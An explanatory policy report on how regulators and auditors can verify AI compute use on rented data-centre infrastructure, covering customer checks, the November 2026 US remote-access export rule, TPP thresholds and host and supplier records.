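# Verifying compute use on infrastructure controlled by a third party

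## Who runs the machines, who uses them and who checks

Verifying compute use means checking a claim about who used a set of computers, for how long and for what. "Compute" means processing power, which in artificial intelligence comes mostly from specialised chips, such as Nvidia's H100, that work together by the thousand in data centres. Because data centres are expensive to build and cheaper to run at scale, many AI developers rent their chips. The information needed for a check is then split between the owner, which knows which chips were assigned to each account and for how many hours, and the renter, which knows what ran on them. An outsider has neither kind of information and must rely on what those two companies hand over or on what it can measure itself.

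The host owns or operates the machines, and the customer rents them and decides what runs on them. The verifier is an outsider who checks how the machines are used, and can be a regulator, an auditor, or another government under a treaty. Upstream parties are companies earlier in the supply chain whose data the verifier may need, such as the chip maker or a large cloud that sells capacity to a smaller reseller.

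Chip suppliers may also need data from the host. A US export rule in force since 19 November 2026 covers chips bound for foreign data centres that give large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other places. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the Commerce Department expects exporters to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, and to treat a refusal to supply those records as a warning sign. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer advises in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) that suppliers and operators may now have to find out who their customers' customers are.

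*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which predates that rule, gives the fullest account of how hosts could act as overseers. It proposes that governments treat hosts much as they treat banks in the fight against money laundering. Hosts would keep records, verify what their customers do, and enforce the rules by cutting off access. The paper's case study was a 2023 US executive order that the next administration revoked in 2025, but the proposal does not depend on it.

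### A rental of 4,096 chips

In a hypothetical case, a customer rents 4,096 H100s from a host for 90 days, a total of 8,847,360 chip-hours. At eight chips per server, the order takes up 512 servers. That is large but not extraordinary, since Oracle's *Deploy a Bare Metal GPU Cluster for AI Workloads* offers clusters eight times the size. When the rental ends, the customer declares that it used the chips to serve an existing model and that it trained only small models. The verifier worries that the customer trained a large one.

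The 8,847,360 chip-hours do little to settle this, because they measure what the host made available. As Heim and colleagues point out, a customer can use the same number of chip-hours for one big training run, several small ones or running a finished model, and the total stays the same even if half the chips sit idle.

In practice, a model is a very large file of numbers called weights, and training sets those numbers. The chips run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired result, calculate how much each weight contributed to the error and adjust the weights slightly. A large run repeats these steps for weeks or months. Pre-training is the first and largest round of training, and fine-tuning is a shorter round that refines a finished model. Inference is using a model to answer requests, with its weights fixed. To "serve" a model is to run inference for users.

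Training a model and serving it to users run on the same chips and consist mostly of the same arithmetic, multiplying large tables of numbers, so looking at the server racks will not show which is happening. But Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) note in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* that a cluster serving a model needs constant internet traffic to reach its users, while a training cluster typically reads data stored on site.

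Lawmakers have tended to set their thresholds in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with fractional parts. A FLOP count measures the total work done, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Chip-hours measure rental time, and converting them into FLOP requires knowing how fast the chips were working. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on models whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the revoked US order used a threshold of 10²⁶, ten times as high. The customer's word "small" has no definite meaning without a figure of this kind.

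### Where the host's control stops

How much a host can tell a verifier depends on which parts of the cluster the host controls. The bottom layer is the building, with its power and cooling. The network between the servers comes next, then the servers and chips, then the firmware, which is low-level software stored on the components that starts and runs them. Some clusters also have a hypervisor, a program that divides a physical server into virtual ones and sits between the customer's software and the hardware. The operating system and drivers come next, and the customer's code, model and data are at the top. Four common arrangements divide control of these layers differently.

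| Layer | Colocation | Bare-metal rental | Virtual machines | Hosted model service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power, cooling | Building operator | Host | Host | Host |
| Network between servers | Customer | Host | Host | Host |
| Servers and chips | Customer | Host | Host | Host |
| Firmware | Customer | Host, though some customers can change it | Host | Host |
| Hypervisor | Customer, if there is one | None supplied by the host | Host | Host |
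| Operating system and drivers | Customer | Customer, or the host with some choice for the customer | Customer | Host |
| Code, model and data | Customer | Customer | Customer | Host runs the model; customer sends requests |

An outsider can learn the least about compute use in a colocation data centre. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) defines this as a data centre where customers install and manage their own networks, servers and storage, while the operator sells space, security, network access, power and cooling. For the purpose of checking use, the customer is therefore its own host. The building's operator can meter electricity and log who enters. eco, a German internet-industry association, maintains that data centres have no direct control over how heavily the equipment is used, because customers drive the workloads. eco was arguing against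 electricity rules for its own industry, but its claim is true of colocation.

In a bare-metal rental, the customer gets whole physical servers without a hypervisor run by the host. Hosts differ a good deal in how much control they keep. Carne et al., in Oracle's account of its own cloud security, describe servers that run no Oracle-managed code and whose firmware the customer may modify. Oracle keeps control through separate hardware. The server's network traffic passes through a control computer that the customer cannot reach, and another device wipes and reinstalls the firmware between customers.

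CoreWeave, which rents out AI clusters, keeps much more control. It supplies the operating system image and the chip drivers, and it monitors the health of every chip. The customer chooses the software versions and when to update them, and manages its own jobs and data. CoreWeave too works without virtual machines, and it handles firmware upgrades and network settings through a separate processor attached to each server.

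Heim and colleagues rate readings from inside the chip, such as how busy its cores are, as difficult to collect on bare metal. That seems right for Oracle's arrangement but too pessimistic for CoreWeave's, where the host's monitoring already extends to the chip. A verifier who sees "bare metal" on a contract therefore also has to ask whose software was on the server.

When a customer rents a virtual machine, the host's hypervisor always runs beneath the customer's operating system. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the US government's standard reference, gives the renter of infrastructure control over operating systems, storage and applications, and leaves everything below them to the provider. Hosts usually adopt virtual machines to share one server among several customers, but SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a comparison of AI clouds, reports that Nebius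 and Crusoe use them even when renting out whole servers, for quicker set-up and network isolation. The hypervisor's position makes it a good place to measure use, but also gives customers with secrets a reason to dislike it.

The customer has the least control in a hosted model service, where it only sends requests to a model that someone else runs. In Mell and Grance's terms this is software as a service, and the customer controls at most a few settings. The service's operator knows which model answered and when. In the invented case, the customer is itself such an operator. It rents servers from the host and serves a model to its own users, and the host may never learn who those users are.

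### Who could have faked the evidence

The same invoice can be good evidence for one verifier and worthless to another, depending on whom each of them trusts.

Heim and colleagues mostly consider the case where the verifier trusts the host but not the customer. The customer can lie in its declaration, but it cannot edit the host's records. They judge billing data, meaning the hardware requested and the hours used, to be very hard or impossible for a customer to alter. Names, addresses and payment details are easier to fake. Readings of power draw and network traffic fall in between, because a customer can reshape its work to disguise the pattern, but doing so usually makes the work less efficient.

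Even an honest host's records have to reach the verifier intact, and one standard tool for checking this is a hash, a short string that a computer calculates from data of any length. Changing even one character of the data changes the string, and nobody can in practice construct other data that gives the same string. A host can therefore give the verifier the hash of each day's log and hand over the log itself months later. The verifier then recalculates the hash and checks that it matches the one received earlier.

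A signer creates a digital signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that data. Hashes and signatures don't show that a record is true, because a host can write a false log, then hash and sign it, and both checks will pass.

A customer may also distrust the host. The host's staff, or a government pressuring the host, might try to copy the weights of a valuable model stored on the host's machines. A previous customer may also have tampered with the machines. Carne describes a 2019 demonstration in which the security firm Eclypsium rented a bare-metal server from another cloud, planted code in the firmware of its management controller, returned the server, and later received it as a new machine with the code still in place. NVIDIA, acting here as an upstream party, requires clouds to restore all firmware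 to a known good state between customers.

A customer who doubts the host cannot rely on the host's own records, and needs proof from the hardware that the host cannot forge. Attestation and trusted execution environments are meant to provide this proof. In attestation, a chip signs a statement about itself and the software it has loaded. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor built to keep the machine's operator out. An honest customer could also use such proof to show a regulator what it ran without revealing its code or relying on the host's word.

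Verification is hardest when the verifier trusts neither the host nor the customer. The clearest case is when the two are the same firm, or nearly so. Heim and colleagues cite Google, which builds data centres for its own products, and the financial ties between OpenAI and Microsoft and between Anthropic and Amazon. They warn that both sides in such arrangements gain from fast progress and have unusually strong reasons to collude in false reports.

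Treaties raise the same problem between states. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for methods that would work even against a government determined to hide a violation. These methods need evidence from instruments or people that neither party controls, such as sensors on power lines, taps on network cables, inspectors and whistleblowers. Detecting a violation would still not settle who is to blame, so Baker and colleagues suggest giving hosts a duty to report. A host that could reasonably have noticed a violation but didn't report it would then begin to look complicit.

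A verifier can move between these positions during a case. If the regulator in the invented case learned that the host owned a large share of the customer, it would need outside evidence to support every invoice it had already accepted.

### What a check can try to establish

The customer's declaration contains several claims, and they are not equally hard to test.

Establishing whom the compute served means identifying the customer and its owners, as well as the customer's own customers if it resells compute or serves others. Heim and colleagues think hosts can probably do this for their largest accounts, given a rigorous enough process. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists identity checks separately from billing records and attempts to classify the work. That separation is sensible because verifying a customer's identity doesn't show what the customer is training.

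A customer's compute use can largely be calculated by multiplying the number of chips by how long they ran and their actual speed. Hosts already hold much of this data. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that hosts report each customer's total in FLOP twice a year.

It is harder to tell what kind of work was done, especially whether it was training or inference, because the verifier has to infer this from indirect signs that a customer can try to disguise. Heim and colleagues thought this was probably feasible for very large jobs. It is harder still to tell which model ran. The customer in the invented case says it served an existing model. In 2024, Heim and colleagues saw no way for a host to confirm such a claim without looking at the customer's code or data, though they hoped trusted execution environments would provide one.

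The last claim, that nothing else ran, is the hardest to prove. The other claims concern work that did happen, so an honest customer can give the verifier traces of it to test. But proving that this work was real doesn't rule out other work alongside it. The verifier has to account for the cluster's whole capacity by listing every chip, establishing how much each could have done, subtracting the work that the customer has declared and shown to be real, and checking that what is left is too small for anything worrying. Even small errors leave room for a lot of undeclared work. In the invented case, one per cent of the chip-hours is about 88,000, equivalent to 41 H100s running continuously for the full 90 days.

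*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) explains why metering electricity may not be enough to detect hidden work, even though that work draws power. The paper assumes that the verifier has a tamper-proof meter and that the declared work really took place, which a meter alone cannot confirm. Even then, the verifier sees only the total power draw, while the operator controls how many operations the machines perform per unit of energy, how much power they draw as overhead, and how the operations are divided between declared and covert work.

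*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into a chip and fitted a statistical model to the permitted work alone. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows in which prohibited training was running, including training under five kinds of disguise. The method needs complete and uncorrupted recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson's permitted work was only idling and inference, whereas the customer in the invented case has declared some small training runs. An alarm triggered by any training would flag those runs, and adjusting it to tolerate them would presumably make a large run harder to detect.

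Another approach is to record the data centre's network traffic and other inputs and outputs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that the verifier capture, hash and timestamp everything that crosses the data centre's boundary, so that it can later ask the operator to show that the declared work matches this record. The method depends on capturing all the traffic. A cable that the verifier missed, or a disk that someone carried out by hand, would leave a gap in the record.

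All of this concerns only the 4,096 chips that the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues treat undeclared work on known machines and work on hidden machines as separate problems, and a verifier has to solve both before it can conclude that no violation took place anywhere. A customer can also evade checks without a secret data centre by renting from a second host. Heim and colleagues thought this was less dangerous than it sounds, at least for the largest models. If the legal threshold sits just above today's models and the next generation needs about ten times the compute, an evader would need more than ten hosts to stay under the threshold at each one. That reasoning does not hold where the threshold is low or the forbidden model is modest in size. The host in the invented case can help to show that nothing else ran on its own 512 servers, but to check the customer's activity elsewhere,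 the verifier needs records from other hosts and a way to recognise the same customer in each of them.

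## Establishing who the compute serves

The company that signs a rental contract may not be the one that benefits from the computing. The signer may belong to another company, train models for a client, or resell time on the chips by the hour. Banks call finding out who is behind an account "know your customer", or KYC. Hosts outside the United States now have a legal reason to do the same, because the US export rule of November 2026 depends on who ultimately receives the compute.

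### From the contract to the people behind it

A host begins by confirming that the customer legally exists. It looks up the company's registration number, address and directors in the public register instead of relying on copies the customer sends. It also checks that the person signing has authority to do so and that payments come from an account in the company's name. A verifier can later use the registration number to match the same customer's records at several hosts.

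Next the host traces who owns the customer, then who owns that owner, until it reaches a company with no parent of its own, known as the ultimate parent. Suppose the customer in the invented case is a Singapore company owned by a Cayman Islands holding company, which is in turn owned by a company headquartered in Chengdu. US chip controls then treat the customer much as they treat its Chinese parent, even if all its staff work in Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, confirmed on 31 May 2026 that its licence requirement for advanced chips applies to such subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

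Shell companies, which do no business of their own, can prevent the host from tracing this chain of ownership. Some company registers do not publish shareholders, and a director hired to sign documents may not know who gives the orders. If the host cannot find out who owns the Cayman company, it must rely on the customer's own account of who is above that company in the chain.

Owners can also hide by splitting their shares. BIS (2025) wrote a rule against this for companies on its Entity List, a register of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US goods. The rule covers any company in which listed parties together hold at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly. Two listed firms holding 30 and 25 per cent would meet that threshold, but a host that looked only for a majority shareholder would miss them. BIS has suspended the rule, until 10 January 2027 according to PolicyRisk's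 *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech* (2026). A host still needs the full list of shareholders to know who controls its customer.

The host then screens every name it has found, including parent companies and directors, against government lists of restricted parties. It should also look for near matches, because the first item in BIS's *Red Flag Indicators*, a checklist for exporters, is a customer whose name or address resembles that of a party barred from receiving US exports. Screening does little to catch a new shell company, which will not be on any list.

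After that, the host asks what the chips are for and judges whether the answer suits the business. The BIS checklist's example of a mismatch is a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. In the invented case, a customer that says it will serve an existing model should be able to name the model, show its right to use it, and give a rough number of users. A company with no product and no users has no obvious need for 4,096 H100s. The host should get the answer in writing so that the verifier can later compare it with measurements.

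The hardest step is identifying the customer's own customers. If the host rents to a reseller and the reseller rents to an AI developer, the host has no contract with the developer and may never learn its name. The host can require the reseller by contract to run the same checks, disclose its large accounts and impose the same terms on any reseller below it, but each additional reseller is another company the host must trust to be honest. A customer that serves a model to the public can hardly identify every user, and trying to would raise privacy objections, but it can usually say which businesses account for most of its traffic.

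All these answers go out of date. The host should repeat the relevant step when the customer has a new owner, takes on a large new client, places a bigger order or changes how it uses the compute. The contract should oblige the customer to report such changes.

Export law has traditionally required much less than this. Under BIS's *Know your customer guidance*, an exporter that sees no warning signs may rely on what the customer tells it and has no general duty to investigate. But it may not deliberately avoid learning the facts. The regulations' definition of "knowledge", which FinIntegrity quotes, includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a regulator can infer that awareness from "willful avoidance of facts".

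### How the checks reached rented compute

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) scheme for compute in 2023. Above a compute threshold, hosts would verify their customers, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. Chip export controls had left a gap, since a company that could not buy advanced chips could still rent them.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule along these lines for US cloud providers. It would have required the providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It would also have required providers to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. That reporting requirement was based on the revoked 2023 executive order.

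BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, relied mainly on controlling where chips went, but also controlled the weights of certain advanced models. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and issued a warning about compute rentals. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025), BIS told suppliers to treat it as a red flag if a data centre anywhere would train AI models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, because such models might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence.

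BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published on 15 January 2026, dealt with chips going to China itself. BIS now considers applications to export certain chips there case by case. The Chinese recipient must have customer checks that prevent unauthorised remote access, and the applicant must give BIS a list of certain intended remote users before BIS decides whether to allow the export. Under the November rule, by contrast, the supplier first judges whether a shipment needs a licence at all, using what the data centre has told it about its customers.

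The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in mid-January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026). The bill would give BIS explicit power to restrict access to chips through cloud services. BIS went ahead without the bill, which had not become law by 18 November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bill will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

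### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication while BIS was still collecting comments. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule and adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it has "knowledge" that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP of compute to or for certain companies. TPP, or "total processing performance", is the measure of a chip's capacity in US export rules, and aggregate TPP is the sum over a group of chips.

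BIS was responding to a change in the chip trade. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of US AI chips after the controls on China tightened, and how data centres there rented compute to Chinese companies. The new rule also requires licences for chips going to those four countries and Brazil, whatever their use, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

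A data centre operator can need a licence even if it imported its chips lawfully years ago. BIS treats a switch from a permitted use to a restricted one as a new transfer, even if the chips stay in the same racks, and the duty to get a licence falls on whoever has the chips. WilmerHale notes that the rule has no exception for foreign data centres run by US companies. But National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. If the host in the invented case keeps its 512 servers in Texas, section 744.24 does not apply to the rental, whoever the customer is.

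#### Which customers count

Law firms describe the covered customers differently. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes anyone located or headquartered in China or another country in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, and anyone owned or controlled by people or companies in those countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) give a narrower test, under which the company or its ultimate parent must have its headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau.

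The rule's text supports the narrower test. BIS's summary describes a restriction on supplying "companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau", and section 744.24 adds companies whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. Ownership and control appear instead in the checks that BIS expects data centres to run. Under Note 3 to the section, which National Law Review quotes, those checks must look for "direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or a D:5 country. Jones Day's description seems to combine the licence test with this wider check.

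A Singapore company might have no corporate parent but be owned mostly by individuals living in Shanghai. The ownership check would reveal this, but under the narrower test the company is not covered if its headquarters really are in Singapore. The host would still have to look closely at where the company is actually run, because BIS added the ownership check to stop firms from escaping "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

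Country Group D:5 has 22 members, including China, Russia and Iran, and US export rules count Hong Kong as part of China. Below, "covered company" means a company that meets the headquarters test.

#### Turning 12 million TPP into chips

A chip's TPP comes from its advertised peak speed:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the numbers)

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The formula includes a factor of 2 because it counts this as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits used to store each number, and including it makes operations on more precise numbers count for more.

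An H100 can perform about 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulate operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832. The TPP is the same for 16-bit numbers, because the chip runs at half the speed but the bit length doubles. A data centre therefore passes the threshold of 12,000,000 with 758 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,832 = 757.96). National Law Review gives the figures for other chips.

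| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

A threshold of 758 H100s is low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, equal to about 1,700 H100s. In May 2025, BIS advised exporters to look harder at data centres of more than 10 megawatts, while 758 H100s fill 95 servers and draw roughly 1 megawatt.

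The 4,096 H100s in the invented case add up to 64,847,872 TPP, about 5.4 times the threshold. If the servers are in Malaysia and the customer is the Singapore company with a parent in Chengdu, the rental exceeds the threshold. A customer that is not itself a covered company can sublet up to 757 chips, just over 18 per cent of the total, to a covered company before the rule applies.

Aggregate TPP measures capacity, not how long it is used. Renting 758 H100s for a day gives the same figure as renting them for a year. A covered company with 757 H100s can therefore train on them indefinitely without crossing the threshold.

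#### Linked sites and combined customers

A host cannot stay under the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between connected buildings, because the rule counts "linked data centers" together. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes these as facilities whose physical or digital networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data between them. A covered company with 400 H100s at each of two linked sites has 12,665,600 TPP, which is over the limit even though each site alone provides only about half the limit.

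The rule is less clear when the 800 chips serve two unrelated covered companies with 400 each. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer think it does not settle whether a host must add separate customers' chips together. The licence condition refers to "companies" in the plural, which gives a cautious host reason to do so. If hosts did not have to do so, one data centre could supply any number of Chinese companies, as long as each stayed under the limit.

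A covered company could also split its order between two unconnected hosts. It would have 1,400 H100s, 700 from each, but the definition of linked data centres does not seem to cover this case because the sites do not work together.

#### Customers' customers

In the rule's preamble, BIS extends the restriction to data centres that rent to a company outside the restricted countries which then serves a covered company. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, this includes training or helping to train AI models for the covered company, and providing it with models. A European start-up that rents chips in Malaysia to build a model for a Chinese client could therefore bring the data centre within the rule, even if nobody at the client logs in.

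This matters in the invented case, where the customer serves a model to its own users. Suppose one of them is a Chinese manufacturer that uses the model to answer emails. The host is over the threshold if the whole cluster counts as compute provided for the manufacturer, but almost certainly isn't if only the chips answering the manufacturer's requests count. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect companies to need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across all their customers. Shared services will make that difficult, because a single chip may answer requests from dozens of businesses in a minute.

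Many hosts' contracts also do not entitle them to this information. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer suggest that data centres may have to amend their customer agreements, and that those customers may have to amend their own terms of service. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask separately who signed the contract and who benefits from the computing.

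#### When a data centre will not answer

Under Note 3 of the rule, if a data centre refuses or is unable to provide enough information about its customer checks, BIS presumes that the chip supplier had "knowledge" of a restricted use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. A supplier that can't resolve it must either obtain a licence or hold back the chips.

That gives chip makers and server companies a strong reason to question hosts. Hosts, in turn, have a reason to question their customers, because a host that cannot explain who rents from it may struggle to buy more chips. The pressure is greatest before delivery. Afterwards the supplier has been paid, and the rule relies more on notice. According to National Law Review, a supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to restricted use will need BIS's permission.

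The presumption is much less useful against a host that lies. A refusal to answer alerts the supplier, but the supplier is unlikely to notice that a complete customer list is false unless it has something to compare the list with.

#### Services already running

A data centre that was already supplying a "significant volume of compute power" to covered companies must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stress that applying by then is not enough. The rule does not define "significant volume" for this purpose. WilmerHale infer that BIS probably means the same 12 million TPP, but note that BIS does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift.

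A 90-day rental already running on 19 November 2026 would end before the 17 February deadline. The rental in the invented case would have done so if it had started a few weeks earlier. It is unclear whether the host could safely let such a rental run without a licence, because the rule does not explain how the 90-day period before the deadline fits with the general ban on new transfers to restricted use.

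#### Doubts about the legal basis

BIS says some of these rentals were already illegal. An older provision, from 2023, restricts exporting chips "for" a covered company, and BIS now applies it when such a company remotely uses more than 50 per cent of a data centre's total compute. The 4,096 chips in the invented case would make up 51 per cent of a data centre with 8,000 similar chips, enough to meet that test. BIS has urged companies that broke the older rule to report themselves.

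Many of those companies will be surprised, because BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside the export regulations, since the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the statutory power to impose every part of the new rule, particularly after BIS supported a bill to grant such power. A court might eventually rule that it does not, so a verifier that relies on hosts' KYC files should include a right to see them in its own agreements.

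### What a verified customer can still conceal

Suppose the host in the hypothetical case completes every step and finds nothing wrong. The customer is a Dutch firm with no parent company, and it sells a writing assistant to European businesses. The verifier now knows whom to question, but not whether the chips served an existing model or trained a new one. It also can't be certain who used the machines, because the customer could have given its passwords to someone else after the checks.

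The November rule's exception for recommender systems has the same weakness. A data centre may supply covered companies above the threshold without a licence if the compute is only for software "exclusively designed and exclusively used to rank, filter, or suggest" products, services or content, and if someone reports the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese online retailer that rents 2,000 H100s in Malaysia could pass every identity check and run a genuine recommender system. Its registration papers and shareholder list would not show whether it also used the chips to train a language model at night.

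## The records that hosts and suppliers must share

Records from the machines can provide some of the information that identity checks miss. Heim and colleagues sort the data that could help a verifier into five categories: customer, billing, cluster, node and workload. A node is a single server, and a cluster is a group of servers linked to work together.

### From invoices to source code

| Category | Who holds it | What it helps to establish | Do hosts already collect it? | How easily a customer can falsify it | Secrets it may reveal |
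|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer: names, payment details, login times, internet addresses | Host | Who rents the machines | Yes | Much of it is easy to fake | Who works for the customer, and where |
| Billing: type and number of servers, hours rented | Host | The most compute the customer could have used | Yes | Very hard or impossible | Size and timing of the customer's projects |
| Cluster: power draw, traffic between servers | Host | How much work ran, and of what kind | Yes, to keep the service healthy | By reshaping the work, probably at a cost in speed | Size of jobs, and how the customer divides them among chips |
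| Node: how busy each chip's cores and memory are | Host or customer, depending on whose software is on the server | The same, in finer detail | Some do | By reshaping the work, probably at a cost in speed | Efficiency of the customer's software, perhaps details of its data |
| Workload: code, data, training settings | Customer | Which model ran, and what it was trained on | No | Easily, by handing over code that it never ran | The customer's most valuable property |

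Billing data is the best place to start and can answer some questions without other records. Heim and colleagues estimate that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, so nobody could have completed one in that time on the 4,096 chips in the invented case. A run above the EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP remains possible.

However, an invoice can give little detail. Hosts may bill on-demand servers by the second or the hour, but they bill reserved servers by the day or month. The invoice for the example rental could be a single line reading "512 servers, 90 days", which would not show that 20 of the servers spent a week under repair.

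Cluster data, even just the wiring plan, can help the verifier judge which servers are working on the same training run. Two servers that cannot exchange data inside the cluster are probably not part of the same run. If the 512 servers were wired as four separate groups of 128, the verifier could worry less about one run that used them all.

Hosts differ in how much node data they can collect themselves. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies between October 2023 and February 2024 and heard that hosts often collect cluster and node readings to understand and optimise their customers' work. A host that leaves no software of its own on a bare-metal server may have to ask the customer for these readings, which are then only as trustworthy as the customer.

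Hosts normally open customers' workload data only with permission, to keep the cluster running, or when the law compels them. Routine requests should exclude this data, since a verifier that collected everyone's code and weights would become an attractive target for thieves.

#### What hosts can already produce

NVIDIA supplies chips to cloud companies and also rents capacity from them. Its published requirements for these hosts (NVIDIA, 2026) cover much of what a verifier would want, so a host would have a weaker case for objecting that detailed records are too much trouble. For every server, the host must report a permanent identifier, the hardware type, the number of chips, the region, the account and project using it, and whether it is switched on and in use. Hosts must also supply repair records, firmware versions and a map of the network switches.

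Under the requirements, a host's metering of dedicated machines must be accurate to within 0.1 per cent each month. In the invented case, an error of that size is about 8,850 chip-hours, equivalent to four H100s running for the whole rental. At least 99.95 per cent of the required telemetry must reach the customer within two minutes. Not every host meets these standards, and NVIDIA relies on hosts to grade themselves on requirements that it cannot easily test. But a host that sells capacity to NVIDIA on these terms would find it hard to convince a regulator that such records are impossible to produce.

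The minimum retention periods are much less useful to a verifier. NVIDIA requires hosts to keep audit logs, which record who did what to the machines, for only 30 days. Hosts must keep evidence from a security incident for at least 12 months, but ordinary telemetry has no fixed retention period. By the time the customer in the invented case makes its declaration, a host that kept audit logs for the minimum period would have deleted the logs from the first 60 days, so the verifier has to ask for the records before the rental begins.

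### What only the suppliers know

A host's records can be accurate and still leave out part of its business. Upstream parties can help the verifier to find the gaps.

#### The chip maker

The chip maker knows which chips exist. Each H100 leaves the factory with its own serial number and secret key, and NVIDIA issues a certificate for that key. The maker also holds reference firmware measurements, the hashes that genuine firmware should produce. A verifier needs these for attestation.

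The verifier asks the host for the serial numbers of its chips, asks the maker for the serial numbers of the chips it shipped to that host, and compares the two lists. If the host lists a serial number that the maker never issued, or that another host also lists, its inventory is wrong. If the maker shipped 5,000 chips and the host lists 4,096, the host must account for the other 904. They may be in another building or waiting for repair, or the host may have sold them.

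The chip maker often sells to a server manufacturer, which sells to the host, so the verifier may need delivery records from both sellers. These records go out of date once a chip changes hands, and they do not show where it is today.

Hosts can complicate the comparison by replacing serial numbers with other codes, which NVIDIA allows its cloud partners to do as long as each chip's code stays the same. A customer can use such a code to follow one chip through several repairs, but a verifier can't match the code to the maker's shipping list unless the host reveals which serial number it replaced.

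#### The wholesale cloud

When a host resells capacity from a larger cloud provider, the provider knows how many servers it supplied and when. The reseller knows who used them but could leave a customer out of its report.

Suppose the host in the invented case is a reseller. It reports that it rented 512 servers to the customer, while the larger cloud's records show that it supplied the reseller with 640. The other 128 servers contain 1,024 H100s, and the reseller must show that it rented them to other customers or left them idle. The gap may mean little for a single customer, but the servers rented to all the reseller's customers, plus any idle ones, should equal the number the cloud supplied.

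The larger cloud can require a separate project for each of the reseller's customers. Its records would then show how many servers each project received, even if the cloud never learned the customers' names. Resellers may dislike this, because their supplier often competes with them for the same customers. A verifier can reduce the problem by collecting both sets of records and showing neither company the other's.

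#### The model developer

In the invented case, the customer serves an existing model that may have been trained years earlier on a different host's machines. The model's developer knows how much compute the original training took, but no one can work that out from the 512 servers. If the customer has fine-tuned the model, that figure can determine the customer's legal duties in the EU.

### The EU's one-third rule

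The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning a company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A cloud company doesn't become a provider just by renting out chips, but a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model can become the provider of the modified version.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original model. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

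The Commission made the threshold relative because training compute depends on both model size and the amount of data. Fine-tuning a large model takes more compute than fine-tuning a small one on the same documents. A fixed limit would apply to a company that fine-tuned the large model but not to one that fine-tuned the small model, although both had made the same kind of change.

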